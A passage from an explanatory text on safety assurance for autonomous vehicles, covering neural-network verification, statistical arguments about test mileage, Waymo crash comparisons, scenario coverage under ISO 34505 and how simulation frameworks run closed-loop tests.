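Even a correct proof of local robustness may have little to do with safety on the road. The transformer problems allow each colour value in a picture to change by 1/255 of its range, a single step on the usual scale. Fog changes most of the picture by far more than that, and changing a pedestrian's coat from light to dark does the same to part of it. In another set of problems, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 mm. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 problems, but the shuttle travels 1 m between frames, 100,000 times as far.

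Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. A set of images large enough to include a foggy version of a photograph also includes every other change of the same size. Some of these changes erase the pedestrian, so no good detector could satisfy the property. Most of the others produce speckled images that no camera would capture, and the verifier must account for them too.

A better approach is to describe the realistic changes with a second network. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator network slants handwritten digits in many ways, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier as a single network. Six tools solved all 72 problems. In another set, which is closer to the shuttle's task, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true value. α,β-CROWN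 solved 20 of these 21 problems, though the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide and each problem covers only a narrow range of distances.

These proofs apply only to images the generator can draw. If it has never learned to draw rain capes, the proof does not cover them. CAMUS's simulator imposes the same limitation. The objection is therefore right about perception. Current proofs cannot show that a detector will find pedestrians in conditions nobody has modelled, and local robustness is at most a minor part of the evidence for such a detector. The objection is much weaker for networks like those of ACAS Xu, because they have only a few inputs, all physical quantities, and a verifier can cover the whole range in which the aircraft will fly.

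### Proofs about a closed loop

But correct advice at each moment does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they respond and on what the system advises a second later. A closed-loop proof has to include the aircraft's motion, usually through reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system can reach.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such states into small cells by position, heading and speed. For each cell, they calculated which states one second earlier could lead into it, and discarded those in which the networks would have given a different command. They repeated this calculation from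 the states that remained. If no states remain, no flight can end in that cell. If the chain reaches back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

A verifier would struggle to analyse the networks at every step of such a chain. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. The networks then have only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run them on every one. The method works for a network of any size or design, but it becomes impractical with more than a few inputs. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so when a proof failed, Bak and Tran refined the grid until they either had a proof or found a collision in the original system.

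Bak and Tran found collisions in the original system, even though their assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed each command immediately and exactly. Katz and colleagues had proved that these same prototype networks never give a "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. Their proofs were correct, but the properties they proved did not guarantee that the aircraft would avoid collisions. Bak and Tran were able to prove the rounded system safe when they placed tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

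For a simpler closed loop, suppose a small network replaces the shuttle's braking rule, taking the speed and the measured distance to a pedestrian as inputs. A verifier proves that the network commands full braking whenever the measured distance is 18 m or less, at any speed up to 10 m/s. Suppose also that the measurement is never wrong by more than 1 m. In the worst case, the pedestrian is just over 17 m away in one frame but the measurement is slightly above 18 m, so the shuttle doesn't brake. By the next frame, the shuttle has moved 1 m and the measurement must be below 18 m, so the network commands braking with just over 16 m left. The shuttle travels 5 m while it reacts and 10 m while it brakes, stopping just over 1 m short of the pedestrian.

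This argument covers every approach in which the measured distance is accurate to 1 m, but not those in which the detector misses the pedestrian, because then there is no measurement.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can address that limitation by dividing the verification work using contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. A verifier can prove the contract for the shuttle's braking network, while the accuracy of the measured distance needs other evidence. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies this idea to ACAS Xu. It proves 177 regions of the input space safe, 125 against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones, and proposes using these results as contracts when verifying a whole aircraft system.

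*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. An engineer can prove a contract in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, or test it in simulation, or assume it, for example because a manufacturer guarantees a sensor. The tool then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement and records which evidence supports which part.

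Vin and colleagues' first example is a car that must brake to keep its distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. They proved this in Lean. The conditions hold in 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the tool could spend all its simulation time on the other 65 per cent.

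After eight hours of simulation, the combined method gave a lower bound of 94.59 per cent on the probability that the car keeps its distance, at 99.8 per cent confidence. Simulation without the proofs about the sensors gave 91.55 per cent in the same time, a figure the combined method had exceeded within 15 minutes. In a second example, in which a drone flies along a wall in wind, 53 per cent of the situations needed no simulation, and the bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence.

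The proofs give a better estimate of the car's safety from the same amount of simulation, but they do not make the car safer. The estimate is also only as good as its assumptions. Vin and colleagues assume, for instance, that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99 per cent of cases. Because the tool adds up the possible failures of the parts, this assumption alone limits the bound to 99 per cent. A bound of 94.59 per cent also allows more than 5 failures in 100 situations, which is far too many for a real car.

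The method also requires proofs. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car, but Claude Code wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement that the tool generates from the contract, so an error by the AI cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted. The engineer still has to choose the right contract.

The car example contains no trained network. It models the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise, which leaves out the clustered missed detections that make real detectors dangerous. The tool's guarantees currently hold only for the simulated car and drone. Vin and colleagues plan to add methods for analysing neural networks and to apply the tool to a real system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

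## How much testing is enough

Anyone running a shuttle among pedestrians would want a much stronger guarantee than the one Vin and colleagues calculated for their simulated car, and would need to know how many tests that guarantee requires. Engineers judge the amount of testing by demonstrated failure rate and coverage. A demonstrated failure rate is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often the system fails in use. Coverage is how much of a defined space, such as the branches of a program or the conditions in an ODD, the tests have exercised.

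### The rule of three over *n*

Suppose the shuttle hits the pedestrian in a fraction *p* of the encounters in which someone steps into its path, and that the encounters are independent. It gets through one encounter safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* encounters with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long run without a collision would take remarkable luck. Testers usually rule out every *p* for which the probability of that luck is below 5 per cent. The largest *p* they cannot rule out satisfies

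(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests without failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A hundred encounters without a collision therefore support a claim of no more than 3 collisions per 100 encounters. Supporting a claim of no more than one in a million takes 3 million collision-free encounters, which would take one shuttle more than 800 years if people stepped out in front of it ten times a day. If one collision occurred, the team would need about 4.7 million encounters in total to support the same claim.

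The confidence level describes how often the test gives a misleading result. A shuttle that averages one collision per million encounters has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million encounters without one.

### The road-mileage argument

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles (440 million km), without a death. Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

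That figure is a minimum because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for two harder tasks, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
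| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if it is in truth 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test fails to detect the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety by test driving alone before releasing it to the public.

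The argument needs four premises: deaths are very rare, the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive in service, the cars stay the same during and after the test, and evidence from before the test doesn't count. If all four hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic.

### Rare deaths and common crashes

Deaths are rare, and the failures permitted in aviation are rarer still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> in a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails about once every 10<sup>10</sup> hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

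Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could seldom afford more than ten copies. Simulation lets testers run many more. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds of computing, a hundred computers can run the shuttle's 3 million encounters in three and a half days, and methods that concentrate on dangerous cases need fewer runs. But the resulting bound applies to simulated encounters, so the main task becomes showing that they resemble real ones.

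The mileages in the table also depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, driving about 580 million miles would give it a better than four-in-five chance of demonstrating that it is safer. If its rate were only 20 per cent lower, it would need 11 billion miles, roughly 20 times as many.

A more radical reply is to count crashes instead of deaths, as Bishop (2016) proposed in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. Bishop read a requirement of about a million miles from Kalra and Paddock's graph, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

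This argument applies to deaths only if a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, there were about 174 reported crashes for each death. A car that avoided nearly all scrapes in car parks but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at full speed would have a very low crash count, but a much larger share of its crashes would be fatal. Crashes are also hard to count before release, because an operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when one seems likely. Testers then have to work out which takeovers prevented a crash.

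### What driverless fleets have recorded

Much better evidence on this now exists, because one company has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same places:

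| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The 95 per cent upper limit on a count of three is under 8, so the reduction would still be at least 86 per cent if the human rate is right. The count may rise a little because Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

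These figures also test Bishop's proposal. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, of which 3 were serious. If the share had been the same as for human drivers, about 10 would have been serious. The ratio between mild and severe crashes therefore changed, in this case for the better. The mix of crashes also changed, as injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent and rear-end injury crashes by only 48 per cent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

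Waymo reports that it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, an article on Waymo's crash reports, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, was hit by another car and died. The death counts in such a comparison whoever was at fault. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to demonstrate a death rate no higher than the national rate in 2013.

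Waymo nevertheless called its results "unequivocal" in its September 2026 announcement. The company chose the method, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

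The result varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The study relies on Waymo for its mileage data. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

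Several objections to these comparisons have some merit, but none comes close to explaining so large a difference. Human drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent.

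Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Using newer cars addresses the concern about vehicle age, but the comparison still includes distracted drivers. Waymo compares itself with all drivers because it wants to measure the effect of its service on the roads as they are. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but there are no mileage figures for them.

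### New roads and new software

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the encounters the system will meet in service. Suppose 2 per cent of the shuttle's encounters will happen at dusk, but all 3 million tests took place at noon. The tests provide no upper bound on its failure rate at dusk, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent, or 20,000 times the target.

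The evidence is also weaker when the tests repeat the same people. If the 3 million encounters involve only 3,000 different people, each of whom steps out 1,000 times, then *n* is only 3,000 for a fault that depends on the person. The tests can rule out a detector that is blind to more than one person in 1,000, but the detector in the earlier example, which can't see certain pedestrians, is right at that limit.

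To compare similar driving, Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers only the cities where its cars already run, which get almost no snow. It also weights the human crash rate by how much the cars drive in each part of a city, but not by time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. The record is therefore good evidence about city streets in warm places. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars deal with construction sites, a problem to which its city miles had little relevance.

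The assumption that the system stays the same is even harder to satisfy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a software change can require new evidence, and that gathering it on the road exposes people to the failures the testers are looking for. Retraining a learned component can change its response to any image. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. It uses a separate review before each release to decide whether the new version is ready.

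Without pooling miles across releases, it is much harder to bound the death rate than to detect a rise in injuries. Infobae reports that Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two reports. Driving that far without a death would bound the death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures. In just 5 million miles, Waymo's cars would normally have 3 or 4 crashes with an injury, while a release that drove no better than people would have about 19. The company would notice the difference, but only after the release had hurt people.

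A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of a program's successive versions and predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They extended the trend to the level that flight software would need, about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. The program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and that no repair introduces a new fault. Neither assumption is safe when the repair consists of retraining a network.

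### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car until it starts to drive. In practice, the developers have test results for its parts, and perhaps proofs. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include such evidence. Before the road test, an assessor uses it to assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor then updates them with the results of the road test.

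Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper on validating software of ultra-high dependability examined how much confidence failure-free testing can justify. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is only one half. A test of practicable length can justify confidence in a billion failure-free hours only if the assessor was nearly that confident before the test began.

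Assessors who use Bayesian inference risk picking a convenient prior without noticing how much it assumes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, and applies it to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

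Suppose that earlier evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that the shuttle fails in at most one encounter in 10 million. The target is one in a million. The least favourable prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10 per cent just above the target. After *n* encounters without a collision, the probability that the shuttle meets the target is

0.9*e*<sup>−*n*/10,000,000</sup> / (0.9*e*<sup>−*n*/10,000,000</sup> + 0.1*e*<sup>−*n*/1,000,000</sup>).

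The assessor's confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 830,000 encounters, little more than a quarter of 3 million. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure at the outset needs 3.3 million, so weak initial evidence does not reduce the amount of testing. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure at the outset has already reached the required confidence and needs no tests.

The amount of testing needed therefore depends on what could justify the 90 per cent. For ordinary software, engineers can draw on a long tradition of reviews and proofs, and *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that they can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Most of the established methods cannot be applied to a learned detector, so prior evidence is scarcest where it would save the most testing. The 90 per cent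 would be easier to justify for a shuttle with independent radar that can also trigger the brakes than for one that relies on the camera alone.

Kalra and Paddock were right that no developer can show through road testing before release that its cars match the human death rate. The largest driverless fleet still has not shown this years after its release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange among safety engineers, questions why the calculation stops at 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use. For crashes and injuries, a few million well-chosen miles are useful evidence, provided that the software and the roads stay much the same.

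### Coverage of code, neurons and data

A random sample of real encounters contains few rare ones. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a wheelchair user at dusk, a shuttle will meet about ten of them in 100,000 pedestrian encounters. Testers use coverage to make sure they test such cases at all, and to measure it they must decide what to count.

Counting the branches of code that tests run helps show how thoroughly ordinary software has been tested, but it is a poor measure for a neural network, because nearly every picture runs them all. In a 2017 paper on a testing tool called DeepXplore, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's units, and a set of tests covers it if at least one input pushes its output above a chosen threshold.

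A neuron does not correspond to a distinct case the way a branch in a program does, because a network's response depends on which neurons are active together. A handful of inputs might activate every ReLU in an ACAS Xu network at least once and still leave nearly all the possible combinations untested. To find out whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified test-image generators to increase it. The tests with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers, so a team that used neuron coverage as a target could end up with worse tests.

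Data coverage relates more directly to the task. The testers divide the pictures by conditions that matter, for instance five kinds of pedestrian, four kinds of light and six ranges of distance, and count how many fall into each of the 120 combinations, or cells. An empty cell is an obvious gap. To claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent in every cell, the testers need, by the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent pictures in each without a miss, or 36,000 in all.

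The same table works for the ODD, with roads, speeds and weather as its headings. It can show that nobody tested the shuttle at its top speed on a shaded road. But if clothing is not one of the headings, the table can be full and the detector can still miss pedestrians wearing a particular pattern.

### From a sentence to a test case

Tests of a whole vehicle need situations that unfold over time, so testers measure coverage in scenarios. They usually start from a functional scenario, a description in words such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of the shuttle". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range for each, for example a shuttle speed of 1 to 10 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a shuttle at 10 m/s with a motionless pedestrian 20 m ahead. Some standards add an abstract scenario between the functional and logical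 ones, which expresses the description in a formal language that a computer can read.

The international standard ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), sets out how to choose scenarios and turn them into test cases. Each test case consists of a scenario, the steps to follow, the platform (a simulator, test track or road) and the result that counts as a pass. The scenarios can come from crash databases, recordings of ordinary traffic or engineers' analysis of what might go wrong.

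The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly. For the parked van, a modest logical scenario might have these parameters:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's speed | 1 to 10 m/s, in steps of 1 m/s | 10 |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 1 to 30 m, in steps of 1 m | 30 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 to 3 m/s, in steps of 0.5 m/s | 7 |
| Pedestrian's height | 1.0 to 1.9 m, in steps of 0.1 m | 10 |
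| Kind of pedestrian | on foot, in a wheelchair, with a bicycle, with a pushchair, on a scooter | 5 |
| Colour of clothing | ten colours | 10 |
| Parked vehicle | van, car, lorry, bus | 4 |
| Position of the sun | twelve positions | 12 |

The product is 50.4 million runs. At ten seconds per run, one computer would take 16 years and a thousand computers about six days, which a well-funded company can afford. If a second pedestrian steps out, with their own speed, height, type and clothing, the count rises 3,500-fold to 176 billion, and the thousand computers would need 56 years to test this one functional scenario on one street in dry weather.

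A common compromise is to choose runs so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, rather than testing every combination. Covering the table this way takes at least 360 runs, the product of the lengths of its two longest lists, and usually not many more. Pairwise tests catch a fault that depends on dark clothing and a low sun, but they may miss one that also requires the person to be small, because that fault depends on three values.

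Testing a high share of combinations does not establish a low failure rate either. The grid gives a child on a scooter at noon the same weight as an adult on foot, however common each is on the campus. It also contains runs in which no shuttle could stop in time. At 10 m/s the shuttle needs 15 m to stop, so a collision with someone standing still 8 m ahead is not evidence against the detector.

Under ISO 34505, testers rate scenarios on several scales. Exposure is the probability that a scenario occurs in real driving. It applies to ranges of values, because any exact combination of continuous values has a probability of zero. Criticality is how dangerous the scenario is likely to be, and testers can calculate it from the expected time to a collision and the expected speed of impact. Complexity reflects how many factors can vary. Testers can estimate the failure rate in service by multiplying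 the failure rate in each group of scenarios by that group's exposure and adding the results across all groups. The estimate depends on accurate exposures, and those for rare groups are based on very few observations.

The standard's clause on the coverage achieved by the executed tests contains recommendations, unlike the neighbouring clauses, which contain requirements. A regulator that wants evidence of coverage still has to decide how much is enough.

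### Situations that nobody listed

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles went around it. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to do the same then collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

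Testers who had covered every scenario in that car's ODD would not have tested it on a freeway, because it was not supposed to drive on one. The crash would also be missing from Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeway driving and any crash in which nothing touches the Waymo.

Coverage is always measured against a list, so a score of 100 per cent gives no information about what the list omits. Unlisted situations occur in road tests about as often as in service. A record of *n* encounters without a failure therefore puts an upper bound on the rate of failures from all causes, including those nobody has thought of, but *n* must be very large.

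Engineers can also use road records to estimate how often the shuttle will meet a kind of encounter that the records don't contain. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the engineers sort 100,000 recorded encounters by kind and find 40 kinds that occur only once, about one encounter in 2,500 will be of a new kind. At ten encounters a day, that is roughly one every eight months, and the engineers could not know in advance whether the shuttle would stop.

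## How a simulation framework works

A simulation framework is a set of programs that simulates encounters engineers want to test, such as the shuttle meeting a wheelchair user at dusk, so they don't have to wait for them to happen.

Before a run starts, the framework loads a scenario description and a map. The description lists who is present, where they start and what they will do. The map contains the lanes, kerbs and crossings, which both the shuttle's planner and the simulated traffic need.

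Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s and the pedestrian stepped out 20 m ahead of it 0.3 s ago. The detector has missed the first three frames, and the shuttle is now 17 m away. The framework works in steps of 0.1 s, one for each camera frame. The next step runs as follows:

1. The sensor model calculates the picture that the camera would take from 17 m. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall is 100 pixels high. The model then adds the camera's own defects, such as blur and noise.
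2. The interface converts the picture to the format that the real camera produces and passes it to the shuttle's software, which is the system under test.
3. The detector finds the pedestrian this time, and the brake controller commands full braking.
4. The interface translates that command into one that the simulated vehicle accepts.
5. The vehicle dynamics model calculates how the shuttle moves. The brakes take effect 0.5 s after the frame, so for now the shuttle covers another metre at full speed.
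6. The models of other road users move everyone else. The pedestrian stands still, while a cyclist coming the other way at 5 m/s advances half a metre.
7. The monitor measures the distance to the pedestrian, now 16 m, and checks it against the requirement that it stay above zero.
8. The scheduler moves the clock to 0.4 s and starts the next step.

Full braking begins at 0.8 s, and the shuttle stops 2 m short of the pedestrian. The monitor records a pass with a margin of 2 m.

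The monitor takes the pedestrian's position from the simulator's records, not from the shuttle's detector, so it can register a collision with someone the detector missed. Some frameworks also give these true positions to parts of the system under test. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a framework for a car that parks itself. In its scenario, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other. The path planner receives the true positions of obstacles, and only the emergency brake relies on the learned detector. If the car hits someone, the engineers know that the planner had correct data. However, these runs can't show how the planner behaves when its data are wrong.

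The interface can affect the result too. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026) describes software that lets driving programs written for one simulator, CARLA, run in others. These programs output steering as a number from −1 to 1, plus throttle and brake commands. For AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, an adapter multiplies the steering number by the largest angle the wheels can turn and converts throttle and brake into a target speed. AlpaSim's own controller then follows the resulting path. If an adapter like this turned the shuttle's full-braking command into a target speed of zero, the simulator's controller would determine how hard the shuttle braked, and the test would no longer examine the shuttle's own brake control.

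### Keeping time

Many simulators stop their clock while the system under test computes. This makes runs repeatable on slow computers, but the software then behaves as if it computed instantly. Suppose that 0.2 s of the shuttle's half-second reaction time is computation. If the simulation leaves this out, the shuttle starts braking 2 m too early. With six missed frames, it stops 1 m short of the pedestrian in simulation but would hit them on the road.

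The length of the step also affects accuracy. The simplest way to calculate motion treats the speed as constant within each step. With steps of 0.1 s, the shuttle's calculated braking distance is 10.5 m instead of 10 m. With steps of 0.01 s, it is 10.05 m. Frameworks therefore usually calculate the physics in much shorter steps than the camera needs, and the scheduler has to keep the two synchronized.

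This becomes harder when the parts come from different companies. Ships are a good example, because one firm may supply the engine controls and another the collision-avoidance system, and neither wants to publish its code. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision-avoidance system against several simulated ships using co-simulation, in which each part is a separate program. A supplier compiles its part into a file that hides the algorithm but has standard inputs and outputs. A program called an orchestrator runs all the parts and passes data between them at fixed communication points. At each point *t*<sub>*i*</sub>,

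*u*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *L* *y*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *y* lists the outputs of all the parts, *u* lists their inputs, and the matrix *L* records which output feeds which input. To test another version of the collision-avoidance system, the engineers replace one file.

The parts exchange nothing between communication points. If the shuttle's framework worked this way with points 0.1 s apart, a brake command issued just after one point would wait for the next, and the shuttle would travel up to 1 m further. A shorter interval reduces the error but takes more computing.

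Two runs of the same scenario with the same software can end differently, for example because programs running in parallel may deliver their messages in a different order each time. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this variation makes differences between simulation and reality harder to measure, although it is not such a difference itself. It also makes repairs harder to check, because a collision that disappears after a change to the code might have disappeared anyway.

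### Which parts are real

The system under test does not have to be software on an office computer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, defines four main arrangements. The last column gives a fault in the shuttle that each arrangement could reveal but the one above it would probably miss.

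| Type of test | What engineers connect to the simulation | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | A high-level model of the algorithm, on an ordinary computer | The rule starts braking at 12 m, but the shuttle needs 15 m |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program itself, possibly close to its final form, on an ordinary computer | The code reads centimetres as metres |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final software on the final hardware of one subsystem | The shuttle's computer can't process ten frames a second |
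| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A real vehicle, on a track or test bed | The brakes respond 0.2 s later than the model assumes |

The regulation also defines driver-in-the-loop testing, in which a person uses a driving simulator. It mainly serves to test how people and automation interact.

The most realistic arrangement allows far fewer runs, so engineers don't use it for every test. Because real hardware generally has to work in real time, three million ten-second encounters would occupy a hardware rig for almost a year. Software-in-the-loop tests can run on hundreds of computers at once.

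Moving a learned component from software to hardware can change its behavior. Engineers often convert a trained network to less precise numbers so that it runs fast enough on a vehicle's chip. The converted network is a slightly different function from the one they tested on their office computers, and it may miss a pedestrian that the original barely detected. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the converted version.

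Lambertenghi and colleagues found that these labels do not determine which parts of a test are real. They instead describe each test by six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and conditions, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which real cars drive on a test field among simulated traffic. The cars receive the positions of virtual vehicles as data over a network. If engineers added a virtual pedestrian to a shuttle test in this way, they would test the shuttle's real brakes but not its detector, because there would be nobody in front of the camera. For tests that need a physical object, the platform has mannequins and driverless vehicles with soft foam bodies.

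The platform also has to synchronise real and virtual clocks. The simplest method that Cui and colleagues use is accurate to 10 ms, during which the shuttle travels 10 cm. That error would be acceptable for most braking tests, and the platform offers more precise methods for the others.

### Hand-built worlds

Some simulators produce no images. Waymax, for example, represents traffic in a simple abstract form, which allows huge numbers of runs and suits tests of planning. A camera-based detector needs images, and there are three main ways to produce them.

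The oldest method is to build the world by hand. CARLA, an open-source simulator based on a video-game engine, contains streets, vehicles and people that artists modelled in three dimensions. Engineers can change the sun, the rain or the height of a pedestrian independently of everything else. The shuttle can also leave its planned route, because the engine stores the whole scene and can draw it from any position.

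Different simulators model different parts of the physics in detail. BeamNG.tech models vehicles as soft bodies that deform. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of simulators, describes it as unmatched for realistic collisions but limited in its weather options. For the shuttle, weather and light matter more than deformation, because the purpose is to find out whether it stops.

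The main cost of a simulator is the labour of building and maintaining its virtual environments. When CARLA moved to a newer graphics engine, its developers also had to transfer CARLA's existing contents, and they warned in *release 0.10.0* (2024) that some functions were not ready. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the older version because the new one had only two maps when that project began, one of them a mine. Some simulators, such as MetaDrive, reduce the work by generating roads automatically. MetaDrive's scenes are not photorealistic, however, which is a greater drawback for testing a detector than a planner.

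### Recorded worlds

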